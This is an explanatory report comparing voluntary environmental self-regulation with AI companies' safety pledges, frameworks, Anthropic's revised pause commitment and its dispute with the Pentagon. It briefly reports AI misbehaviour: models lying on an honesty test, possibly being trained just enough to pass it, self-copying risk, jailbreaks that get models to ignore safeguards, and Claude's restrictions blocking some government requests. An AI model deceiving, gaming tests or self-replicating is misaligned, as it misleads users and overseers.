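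Punishment therefore silences the companies with good prospects and poor information. They gain little from announcing a success that everyone expected, and they lose a lot by admitting a failure. Silence is also fairly safe for them, because outsiders cannot tell whether they are hiding something or don't know. Companies with worse reputations respond to the same pressure by disclosing more. Lyon and Maxwell point to evidence that fits this second result. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989, major oil companies on average doubled the space given to environmental matters in their annual reports.

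One proposal is to encourage companies to adopt internal systems that measure their environmental effects. If everyone knows that a company measures its pollution, people start to suspect bad results when it publishes none. The AI equivalent would be a known, regular programme of safety tests. Without one, critics who attack a system card for reporting only the favourable results might push a developer with patchy testing to publish less. The comparison is imperfect, because the model behind the proposal assumes that outsiders can verify everything a company publishes, and they often cannot verify an AI company's account of its own tests.

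Companies also "communicate based on who's watching them most closely", Lyon says in the University of Michigan's *Brownwashing*. Growing companies and those seeking regulatory approval for new projects were more likely to exaggerate their environmental record. Others played down real achievements, which is the "brownwashing" of the title.

### Ethics washing and safetywashing

Critics of the AI industry have adapted the idea of greenwash. One of their terms, "ethics washing", became common among legal scholars, philosophers and campaigners around 2018 and 2019. They used it for ethical principles, advisory boards and sponsored debates that, in their view, companies offered in place of binding rules. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, applied the term to the group's guidelines in 2019, after the group had dropped the list of AI uses that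 he wanted to prohibit.

"Safetywashing" is more common among people who worry about severe risks from advanced AI, who use it for companies that present ordinary product work, or work that speeds up AI development, as a contribution to safety. In 2024 Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues used it in a narrower technical sense, for passing off gains in a model's general ability as progress on safety. They found that scores on many popular safety tests rose closely with general ability. For instance, a model that knows more may give fewer false answers even if nobody has worked on its honesty.

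Both terms describe claims that cost a company little beyond what it would have spent anyway. In the signalling model, *c* is then close to zero for sincere and insincere companies alike, so customers can't infer a company's intentions from the claim. When a company reports a safety improvement, it is useful to ask whether the improvement would have come with the next model regardless.

It is also easy to accuse a company of image management. Lyon and Maxwell complain that popular use of "greenwash" is so broad that even a book on the subject never defined it, and "safetywashing" could easily become as vague. Their own definition is fairer because it requires a critic to name the bad news that the company left out. Activists can also target companies unevenly. BP, which advertised its efforts on climate change, won a mock award for greenwash at the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg, while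 Exxon, a loud sceptic about climate change, attracted less attention.

### Responsible Care

The US chemical industry is one of the best tests of what companies do when they get credit for promises nobody enforces. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish between companies. In 1989 the industry's trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with a scheme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

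Members accepted ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what procedures companies should have, but not how far to cut pollution. A company could satisfy the requirement to keep reducing waste by redesigning its production or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled none in the scheme's first decade.

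In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies. They used the toxic emissions reports that the law required from 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each plant was above or below that level.

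Companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were more likely to be members. So were large and well-known companies and those in dirtier parts of the industry. After joining, members reduced their relative emissions no faster than non-members. Some of King and Lenox's estimates showed members improving more slowly, but the difference was not statistically significant under a stricter method, so they treated it as weak evidence. They also warned that members might have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully.

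The comparison with non-members was essential because toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period. A typical member could truthfully have advertised a large improvement and credited the scheme for it. But members improved at about the same rate after 1990 as before, while the rate for non-members rose. King and Lenox suggest that the scheme may have directed outside pressure towards the companies that had not joined.

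They give two reasons why a scheme without sanctions attracts weak performers. First, heavy polluters have more to gain from membership because they face more lawsuits and more attention from campaigners and regulators. After an accident, a member can argue that it followed accepted practice and was not negligent. Second, membership makes companies look alike, which helps the worst of them most. In terms of the signalling model, *R* was largest for the companies with most to hide, self-assessment kept *p* low, and the absence of expulsions kept *F* close to zero.

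Later research partly confirms this picture. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe sharp disagreement among economists over whether voluntary pollution schemes work well or are useless or even harmful. For Responsible Care, estimates for 1988 to 2001 that adjust for the kind of company that joins show that members' plants emitted about 16% more toxic pollution than comparable plants. But similar estimates show that membership reduced accidents by 0.7 to 3 a year for every 100 plants. A plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own property, while its neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution. If so, companies may neglect the parts of a voluntary code that protect other people rather than themselves.

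The industry also changed Responsible Care. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Terry Yosie defended the scheme, saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification. He added that the Johannesburg summit had recognised the scheme as one of the world's leading initiatives of its kind. From 2005, every member had to obtain outside certification.

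King later took a more favourable view of the scheme. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he credits the chemical industry with adding outside verification and a system for disciplining members. He says his more recent research suggests that the scheme had a positive effect, with members becoming more likely to have management systems that reduced the toxic chemicals they generated. He also reports that the scheme had raised chemical companies' share prices by easing public concern, which suggests that companies benefited from belonging.

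Studies of the certification rule are less encouraging. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions, on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) examined 1,136 plants over the same years and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. An auditor who confirms that a company has the right procedures may learn little about how much it pollutes. AI companies could also pass an audit of their paperwork while their models remained easy to misuse.

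Sanctions may matter more than certificates. In 2003 Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade-association schemes and found that those with a history of expelling members had avoided attracting the heavier polluters, although four schemes are too few to show that expulsion was the reason. King and Lenox draw a similar contrast with the US nuclear power industry, which set up its own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, backed by a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute twice passed its assessment of a member to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

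## Have AI companies kept their safety promises?

Economists could test Responsible Care because US law required chemical plants to report their toxic emissions, whether or not their owners had joined the scheme. No law has produced a comparable record of AI companies' safety work, so anyone checking their promises depends mainly on what the companies publish.

### Scoring the White House pledges

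Wang and colleagues used their thirty yes-or-no questions to score all sixteen signatories of the 2023 pledges, based on documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. They read blog posts, technical reports, system cards and policies, and used an AI search tool to find anything they had missed. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-question pairs and justified every score with a quotation. They agreed on 76% of the pairs, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Vague wording in the pledges caused much of the disagreement.

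OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest with 13%. The average was 53%, though the abstract of the conference version by Wang and colleagues gives 54%. Companies did far better on some commitments than on others.

| Commitment | Average score | Companies with full marks | Companies with zero |
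|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on AI-generated images and audio | 92% | 14 | 1 |
| Public reporting | 64% | 1 | 0 |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 1 | 0 |
| Information sharing | 53% | 2 | 0 |
| Testing by red teams | 35% | 2 | 6 |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | 0 | 5 |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 3 | 8 |
| Protection of model weights | 17% | 0 | 11 |

The average for labels is high partly because companies that make no images or audio received full marks. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%. The average for model weights depends on how Palantir is scored. Wang and colleagues count it among the eleven zeros in one place and give it full marks in another. With full marks for Palantir, the average rises to 23%, which is still the lowest of the eight averages.

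Small gaps between the top companies mean little. OpenAI beat Anthropic by one question. Anthropic lost three points on the commitment to help with problems such as climate change, which has nothing to do with the safety of its own models, and without that commitment it would lead OpenAI 89% to 85%. No reasonable weighting would close the gap between either company and Apple.

A zero means the researchers found no public document good enough to show that the company had done what the question asked. It does not prove the company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could honour the other seven in private and still score badly. A low score on public reporting is stronger evidence of a broken promise, because the company promised to publish the missing document. But the pledges cover only models more powerful than earlier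 ones, and Wang and colleagues scored each company's main model, which may not have been covered.

A point can also overstate how well a company has kept a promise, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company's other conduct worked against it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting the sexual exploitation of children there.

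A yes-or-no score also doesn't show how well a company did the work. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first pledges, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman judged that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders for reporting certain flaws, but not for reporting jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Meta did not test whether its models could copy themselves, a risk named in the pledges. It replied that it tested for a related ability, carrying out cyberattacks without human help.

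Transformer also cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o in one week. A whistleblower said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. Wang and colleagues nevertheless gave OpenAI full marks for red-teaming. They assessed whether a company had tested its models and for which risks, but not how long it had spent testing them.

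The study cannot show that the pledges changed what companies did. Nobody scored the companies before they signed, and the study does not compare them with AI companies that never signed, the kind of comparison that exposed the weakness of Responsible Care. Some of the conduct would probably have happened anyway. For example, every company described what its models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, but none earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

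The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Both groups had more than fifteen months to publish their evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the pledges suited the first group's existing business better. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Membership may have made them more careful, or careful companies may have been more likely to join.

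### Three disputed launches

A study that counts published documents will miss a company that publishes a rule and then doesn't follow it. The Midas Project looks for such cases, and Gallagher describes four. The project picked them because it thought something had gone wrong, so they show how promises can fail but not how often.

OpenAI's central claim in its dispute with critics over GPT-5.3-Codex was that the safeguards against misaligned behaviour applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Gallagher adds two facts that weaken this defence. First, OpenAI said in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the safeguards associated with high capability in cybersecurity, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Second, OpenAI said that it had no robust way to test for long-range autonomy,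 so under its own interpretation the safeguards depend on a finding that it cannot reliably make. In OpenAI's favour, it disclosed the mismatch itself.

On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google's further tests had shown the release to be safe.

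The following week Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro and published a separate model card for it (a report much like a system card). Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this new model, and that for seven days Google had cited tests of the previous one. The inference is plausible but unproven. If Google tested the new model before launch, it may have kept its promise to evaluate and failed only to show the results, but customers would have been unable to tell whether it had tested the model at all.

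xAI set itself a numerical limit, which should have made a breach easy to see. Its first draft framework, in February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders. The fuller version that followed in August, six months after the company's own deadline, ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company replied that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding.

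xAI's reply resembles OpenAI's, since both companies argued that the rule did not cover the model in question. But Gallagher cites no exemption for coding models in xAI's framework, and argues that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it writes and runs software than when it only chats. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just inside the limit. The company may have made the model more honest, or it may have trained the model just enough to pass. One score on one test cannot distinguish the two.

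| Case | Type | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Disputed wording | A ruling from somebody outside OpenAI |
| Google, Deep Think | Disputed wording and disputed facts | The date of Google's tests and the model it ran them on |
| xAI, Grok Code Fast 1 | Ignored rule, unless the framework exempts coding models | The text of such an exemption |
| Anthropic, pledge to pause | Changed rule | Nothing further, since Anthropic announced the change |

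An independent reviewer with access to the companies' records could probably have resolved the first three cases in a few days. In Anthropic's case, it is already clear that the company changed its rule, but people disagree about whether it was entitled to do so and whether the old rule could have worked.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the change, Anthropic promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. This was the strictest form of the if-then commitment, because it covered training as well as release and its headline promise made no exception for cases where a rival pressed ahead.

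Anthropic had already been making the policy more flexible, as the changelog in the July 2026 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* shows. In October 2024, the company stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and asked instead for an overall argument that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold. It also extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval encouraged frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones. In March 2025, it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level before its models reached the level below.

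Anthropic also reviewed its own first year under the policy. Besides the round of tests it finished three days late, it reported that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. In one area of risk, its tests had not been designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had made its models appreciably more dangerous, and wrote more flexible rules.

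The if-then commitment had its clearest success in May 2025, when Anthropic activated the third level of safeguards without waiting for proof of danger. It did so because it could no longer argue convincingly that its newest model would give little help to someone making a biological weapon. Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise the idea of such policies in 2023 and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* how the policy helped. Filters that block dangerous requests can annoy customers and slow the product down, and building them requires help from many departments with other priorities. A public goal, backed by the leadership, made it easier for the people working on the filters to get that help. Karnofsky is confident that Anthropic would not have achieved such strong protection without something like the policy, but he is unsure whether it was worth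 all the effort.

The next levels were much harder to meet. Staff generally understood them to require protecting the model weights from state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders thought its models could well reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the company's products so severely that the effect would be much the same. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the highest of RAND's own security levels was "currently not possible" for anyone to reach.

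### What replaced the pledge

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, lists the company's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the industry in another.

The two columns are similar for today's risks but differ widely for later ones. Anthropic promises to keep or improve its existing protections against biological weapons that someone with basic scientific training could make, and expects to meet the industry standard. For AI that could dramatically speed up AI research, it recommends that every frontier developer show that even the most powerful states could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. At that stage, Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious research projects on security, keep central records of all critical development work and examine its models systematically for bad behaviour. It says it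 "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" beyond that.

Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals with target dates. It may revise these goals, but says it will try not to lower one simply because it has failed to reach it. It must disclose in its regular risk reports when a model poses a significant risk. If it decides to go ahead with such a model largely because rivals' models are already dangerous, it must publish its comparison with those rivals and explain what it has done to press for regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve such a decision, along with the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy.

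Anthropic's policy requires outside review only when a risk report covers a model that could dramatically accelerate AI research and the report's public version omits too much for an outside expert to judge the conclusions. No Anthropic model met the first condition when the policy took effect, although Anthropic said it was already running trials of outside review.

Customers who had relied on the pledge therefore lost a promise about how Anthropic would act and got several promises to disclose information instead. GovAI was critical at first, because the change made it more likely that Anthropic would release models with unacceptable risks. Its researchers became more favourable after studying the roadmap and the risk reports, though they noted that both still rely largely on Anthropic's own account. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse.

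### The reasons and the critics' answer

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a Time interview in which Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objected to making unilateral promises while competitors were "blazing ahead." Anthropic's policy gives the same reason, that if one company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections" would set the pace, but Anthropic admits in the same passage that this situation had not yet arisen. It gave up the pledge because it expected to face that choice, before any model had required it to pause.

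Karnofsky, who writes for himself and not for the company, puts less weight on competition and more on faults in the original design. He thinks public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. Goals that nobody knew how to reach had produced little urgency at Anthropic, and they had created pressure, which he felt himself, to conclude that models lacked dangerous abilities.

He also doubts that a pause by one company alone would persuade anybody. A company may be unable for a long time to show either that its model is safe or that it is dangerous. Nine months after Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards, and despite a costly controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks that if it had halted all development on such evidence, governments would mostly have concluded that it was raising a false alarm.

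Karnofsky also denies that a voluntary pause was ever the main purpose. In 2023 the research organisation METR, with which he developed the idea, suggested that companies include an exception. A developer could continue if others' work posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other remedies, provided that it told its staff, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky says Anthropic's policy had always included similar language, but he accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

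In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled that in almost every conversation he had on the subject, Anthropic employees contrasted the policy with vaguer promises not to push AI capabilities forward. They told him the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the new version broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Someone might, for example, have taken a job at Anthropic or recommended its products because of the pledge.

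Karnofsky makes a good case that the pledge was badly designed, but a weaker one that nobody should have relied on it, because an exception in the text does little to correct what employees tell people in conversation. Critics who think Anthropic broke its word can still give it some credit for doing so openly. Zvi Mowshowitz considers that more honest than breaking a commitment silently later, and much better than rewriting the policy just before a launch.

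### What a lone pause costs

Karnofsky does not believe that any frontier developer would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. A simple calculation shows why he may be right.

Suppose that companies A and B each have a new model that needs six more months of safety work. A company that pauses earns a reward *R* from customers and governments. If only one company pauses, it also loses business worth *L* to its rival. If both pause, each gains a further *S* from a safer industry, perhaps because no accident frightens customers away. The table shows each company's gain or loss compared with what it would earn if both continued, assuming that *R* is $20 million, *L* is $50 million and *S* is $10 million.

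| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gains $30 million, B gains $30 million | A loses $30 million, B gains $50 million |
| A continues | A gains $50 million, B loses $30 million | No change for either |

A does better by continuing, whatever B does. If B pauses, A gains $50 million instead of $30 million, and if B continues, A avoids a loss of $30 million. B faces the same figures, so both continue, even though each would be $30 million better off if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

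A company that pauses alone will keep to the pause only if *R* is greater than *L*. With these figures, customers and governments would have to raise the reward from $20 million to more than $50 million. Alternatively, they could punish a company for breaking its pledge, but the penalty would have to exceed $30 million, the company's net loss from pausing.

Now suppose A promises to pause if and only if B does, and B believes it. B can no longer take A's customers while A waits, because A will continue if B does. Neither gains anything if both continue, but each gains $30 million if both pause, so B has a reason to pause.

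Once B has paused, A could still break its promise and gain $50 million by carrying on, which is $20 million more than it earns by pausing. A penalty of just over $20 million is therefore enough to make A keep its promise. In general, outsiders need a penalty above *L* − *R* to enforce a lone pause, but only above *L* − *R* − *S* to enforce one that a rival has joined. Conditional promises need a smaller penalty because a company that keeps one also benefits from a safer industry.

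Promises to pause only if other companies do also have weaknesses. B could announce a pause and secretly carry on. B gains by cheating if A takes more than about three and a half of the six months to notice, assuming that B takes A's business at a steady rate and loses its reward once A finds out. Adding companies makes the problem worse, because a promise to pause only if everyone does becomes worthless as soon as one company refuses.

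B may also prefer the race. If it is slightly behind and expects to gain $40 million by catching up, it will turn down a joint pause worth $30 million. Karnofsky believes some real companies are in this position. He doesn't think the prisoner's dilemma describes the industry, because firms not far behind the leaders would treat a leader's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. If so, Anthropic gives up little by making a conditional promise, but the promise changes nothing, and only a rule that binds every company would produce a pause.

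### Promises tied to rivals' conduct

Anthropic did not entirely give up pausing. An appendix to version 3.0 of its policy contains three commitments that depend on what its rivals do.

Anthropic promises to delay development and release if it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one. The delay would last until Anthropic can show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until its lead disappears. *L* in the table is then small, because no rival is in a position to take its customers. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic promises to do at least as well and to delay until it can. This is close to the conditional promise in the example. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises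 to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

These promises are weaker than they look. Anthropic decides whether the evidence about its rivals is clear or strong enough, and it warns that it will often lack the information to know. A single careless competitor can cancel the second promise. The first two also apply only to highly capable models, which Anthropic defines. Version 3.0 described a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

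In July 2026 Anthropic revised this threshold so that a model would not cross it if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress were dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. The company argues that a steady trend is likely to continue rather than suddenly accelerate. That is a reasonable view of the danger it has in mind, but the revision also removes one case where someone might have argued that the promises to delay applied.

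Other revisions since February have strengthened some commitments and weakened others. The April text clarified that Anthropic could still pause whenever it saw fit, and the July edition says that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases that the appendix does not cover. The July edition also requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction in its public risk reports. But the company now only has to share the unredacted reports with 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with ordinary clearance could read them. According to Anthropic, the July edition was still current on 2 December 2026.

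OpenAI and Google wrote exceptions into their safety frameworks before Anthropic dropped its pledge. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, determine that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that whether it adopted the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

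All three companies therefore tie some of their conduct to their rivals' and judge for themselves whether the condition holds. OpenAI's safeguards stay in force unless it finds that a rival has been careless, whereas Anthropic's promises to delay take effect only if it finds that its rivals are far behind or have been careful. This difference matters mainly when a company has poor evidence about its rivals, because OpenAI must then keep its safeguards while Anthropic is free to proceed. OpenAI's rule is better for customers in that respect, as long as OpenAI doesn't read its requirements as narrowly as it did for GPT-5.3-Codex.

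### A pause without a pledge

Anthropic's pause of 30 November 2026 gives a first indication of what stopping costs a leading company. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to strengthen its protections against unauthorised hacking, and that Dario Amodei might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news.

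If investors were reacting to the pause itself, they expected *R* to exceed *L*, at least for six weeks. But the share price is a poor measure of either. Investors also learned from the announcement that a new model was on the way, and Amodei called at the same time for federal rules on pausing that would bind Anthropic's competitors too. Six weeks is also a short time for customers to switch suppliers, so this pause cost Anthropic far less than the years of delay that Karnofsky thought the old pledge might require.

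In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which announced the pause, Amodei (2026) writes that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Other companies may be willing too. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that OpenAI also wants to pace development, which is when conditional promises have the best chance of working. If Anthropic extends its delay in January while its rivals release new models, it will begin to face the kind of competitive disadvantage that its old pledge might have imposed.

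## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and users left ChatGPT?

Anthropic's six-week pause in November 2026 put little of its business at risk. Its refusal in February to drop two limits on how the US military could use its models was far more expensive. The government tried to shut the company out of federal work, consumers pushed its app to the top of the charts, and OpenAI, which had taken a Pentagon contract the same day, rewrote part of that contract within days. The episode is the best evidence so far of what happens when the public rewards a safety commitment and a government punishes it.

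### The two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work with looser rules than the public one. Its usage policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision.

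*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the dispute, and neither side contested most of the facts in it. The two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping it. The Pentagon had not treated the limits as a danger. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

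In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, one on weapons and one on surveillance. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for weapons decisions in which a mistake could kill people. He also argued that AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not protect them. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

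The Pentagon objected to Anthropic deciding which lawful military uses of its AI to allow. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), ordered that every AI contract include the phrase "any lawful use". His under secretary, Emil Michael, later told the court that Anthropic had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. A commander could reasonably find that unacceptable. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon's position by arguing that a supplier of critical technology creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of it.

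### From a deadline to a blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence contracts. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which would let the government compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

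Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media and added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He accused Anthropic of "corporate virtue-signaling".

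The formal designation followed on 3 March and was narrower than Hegseth's post. It barred contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work, but not in their other work. On the morning of 4 March, Michael was still sending Amodei draft contract language and wrote that they were "very close here". Anthropic received its formal notice the same day.

### OpenAI's deal

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). OpenAI accepted the principle that the Pentagon could use its models for any lawful purpose but said that, like Anthropic, it ruled out their use for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons.

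Anthropic's limits would have applied even where the law allowed the conduct. OpenAI's first version relied on existing law and Pentagon policy. Its restriction on autonomous weapons, for example, applied only where those rules already required human control, so the protection could change if the rules did. But OpenAI said it would run its models only in the cloud, keep its own safety software in place and involve staff with security clearances. Anthropic had no comparable view of how the Pentagon used Claude. OpenAI's limits were therefore weaker as written but possibly easier to check, at least for OpenAI.

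In a message to staff, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". His opinion is weak evidence because he was a competitor who had just lost the business, but members of the public made much the same complaint.

Early the following week, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had rushed the announcement and that the deal had looked opportunistic and sloppy. OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording that barred the intentional use of OpenAI's models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance based on personal data bought from commercial brokers. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement to use the models.

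The amendment addressed part of Amodei's objection, since agencies can often buy such data lawfully. It did less about weapons. The word "intentional" also leaves room for surveillance that an agency describes as incidental, and outsiders cannot check compliance on classified systems. Even so, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI a limit close to one it had refused from Anthropic.

### Two laws and two rulings

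Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws. The courts have since reached opposite results, and each may be right about the law it considered.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled that the designation before her and the wider ban on Anthropic's products were unlawful. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a fair chance to respond, and misused a 2010 law on sabotage by adversaries. MeriTalk reports that her decision permanently blocks the designation but lets the Pentagon choose another supplier by lawful means. The government said it would appeal, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*.

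The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, because Congress gave that court sole power to review designations made under a broader 2018 law. On 25 September the court upheld the Pentagon's decision two to one. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

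| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Risk the law covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
| Why the court thought the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Next step | Government said it would appeal | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

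The wording of the two laws explains much of the split. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the Washington majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the judges held that a supplier can be a risk under the broader law without a bad motive. They accepted that Anthropic shaped Claude's behaviour with noble intentions, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

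The courts also weighed the technical risk differently. Michael's four-page memorandum, the government's main justification, warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and Lin noted that the government had largely abandoned the claim. The government then argued that Anthropic could build its preferences into the next version. Lin answered that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new version before using it. The Washington majority was less reassured, because the military needs regular updates and Anthropic trains each one.

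*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the appeals court's majority pointed to built-in restrictions that had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. One case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with how Anthropic fixed the problem. The Pentagon also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation abroad. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

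On free speech, the two courts disagree about what the government was punishing. Lin relied on the government's own words. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "rhetoric" and "ideology", and Michael's memorandum listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk had grown. She added that nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the argument became public. The Washington majority thought the exclusion was sufficiently explained by Anthropic refusing an essential contract term. The timing fits both views, because the punishment came one day after Amodei's public statement and on the day the deadline expired. Lin's reading better explains Hegseth's posts, while the majority's explains why the Pentagon had tolerated years of Anthropic's advocacy for AI regulation and acted only when the company would not sign.

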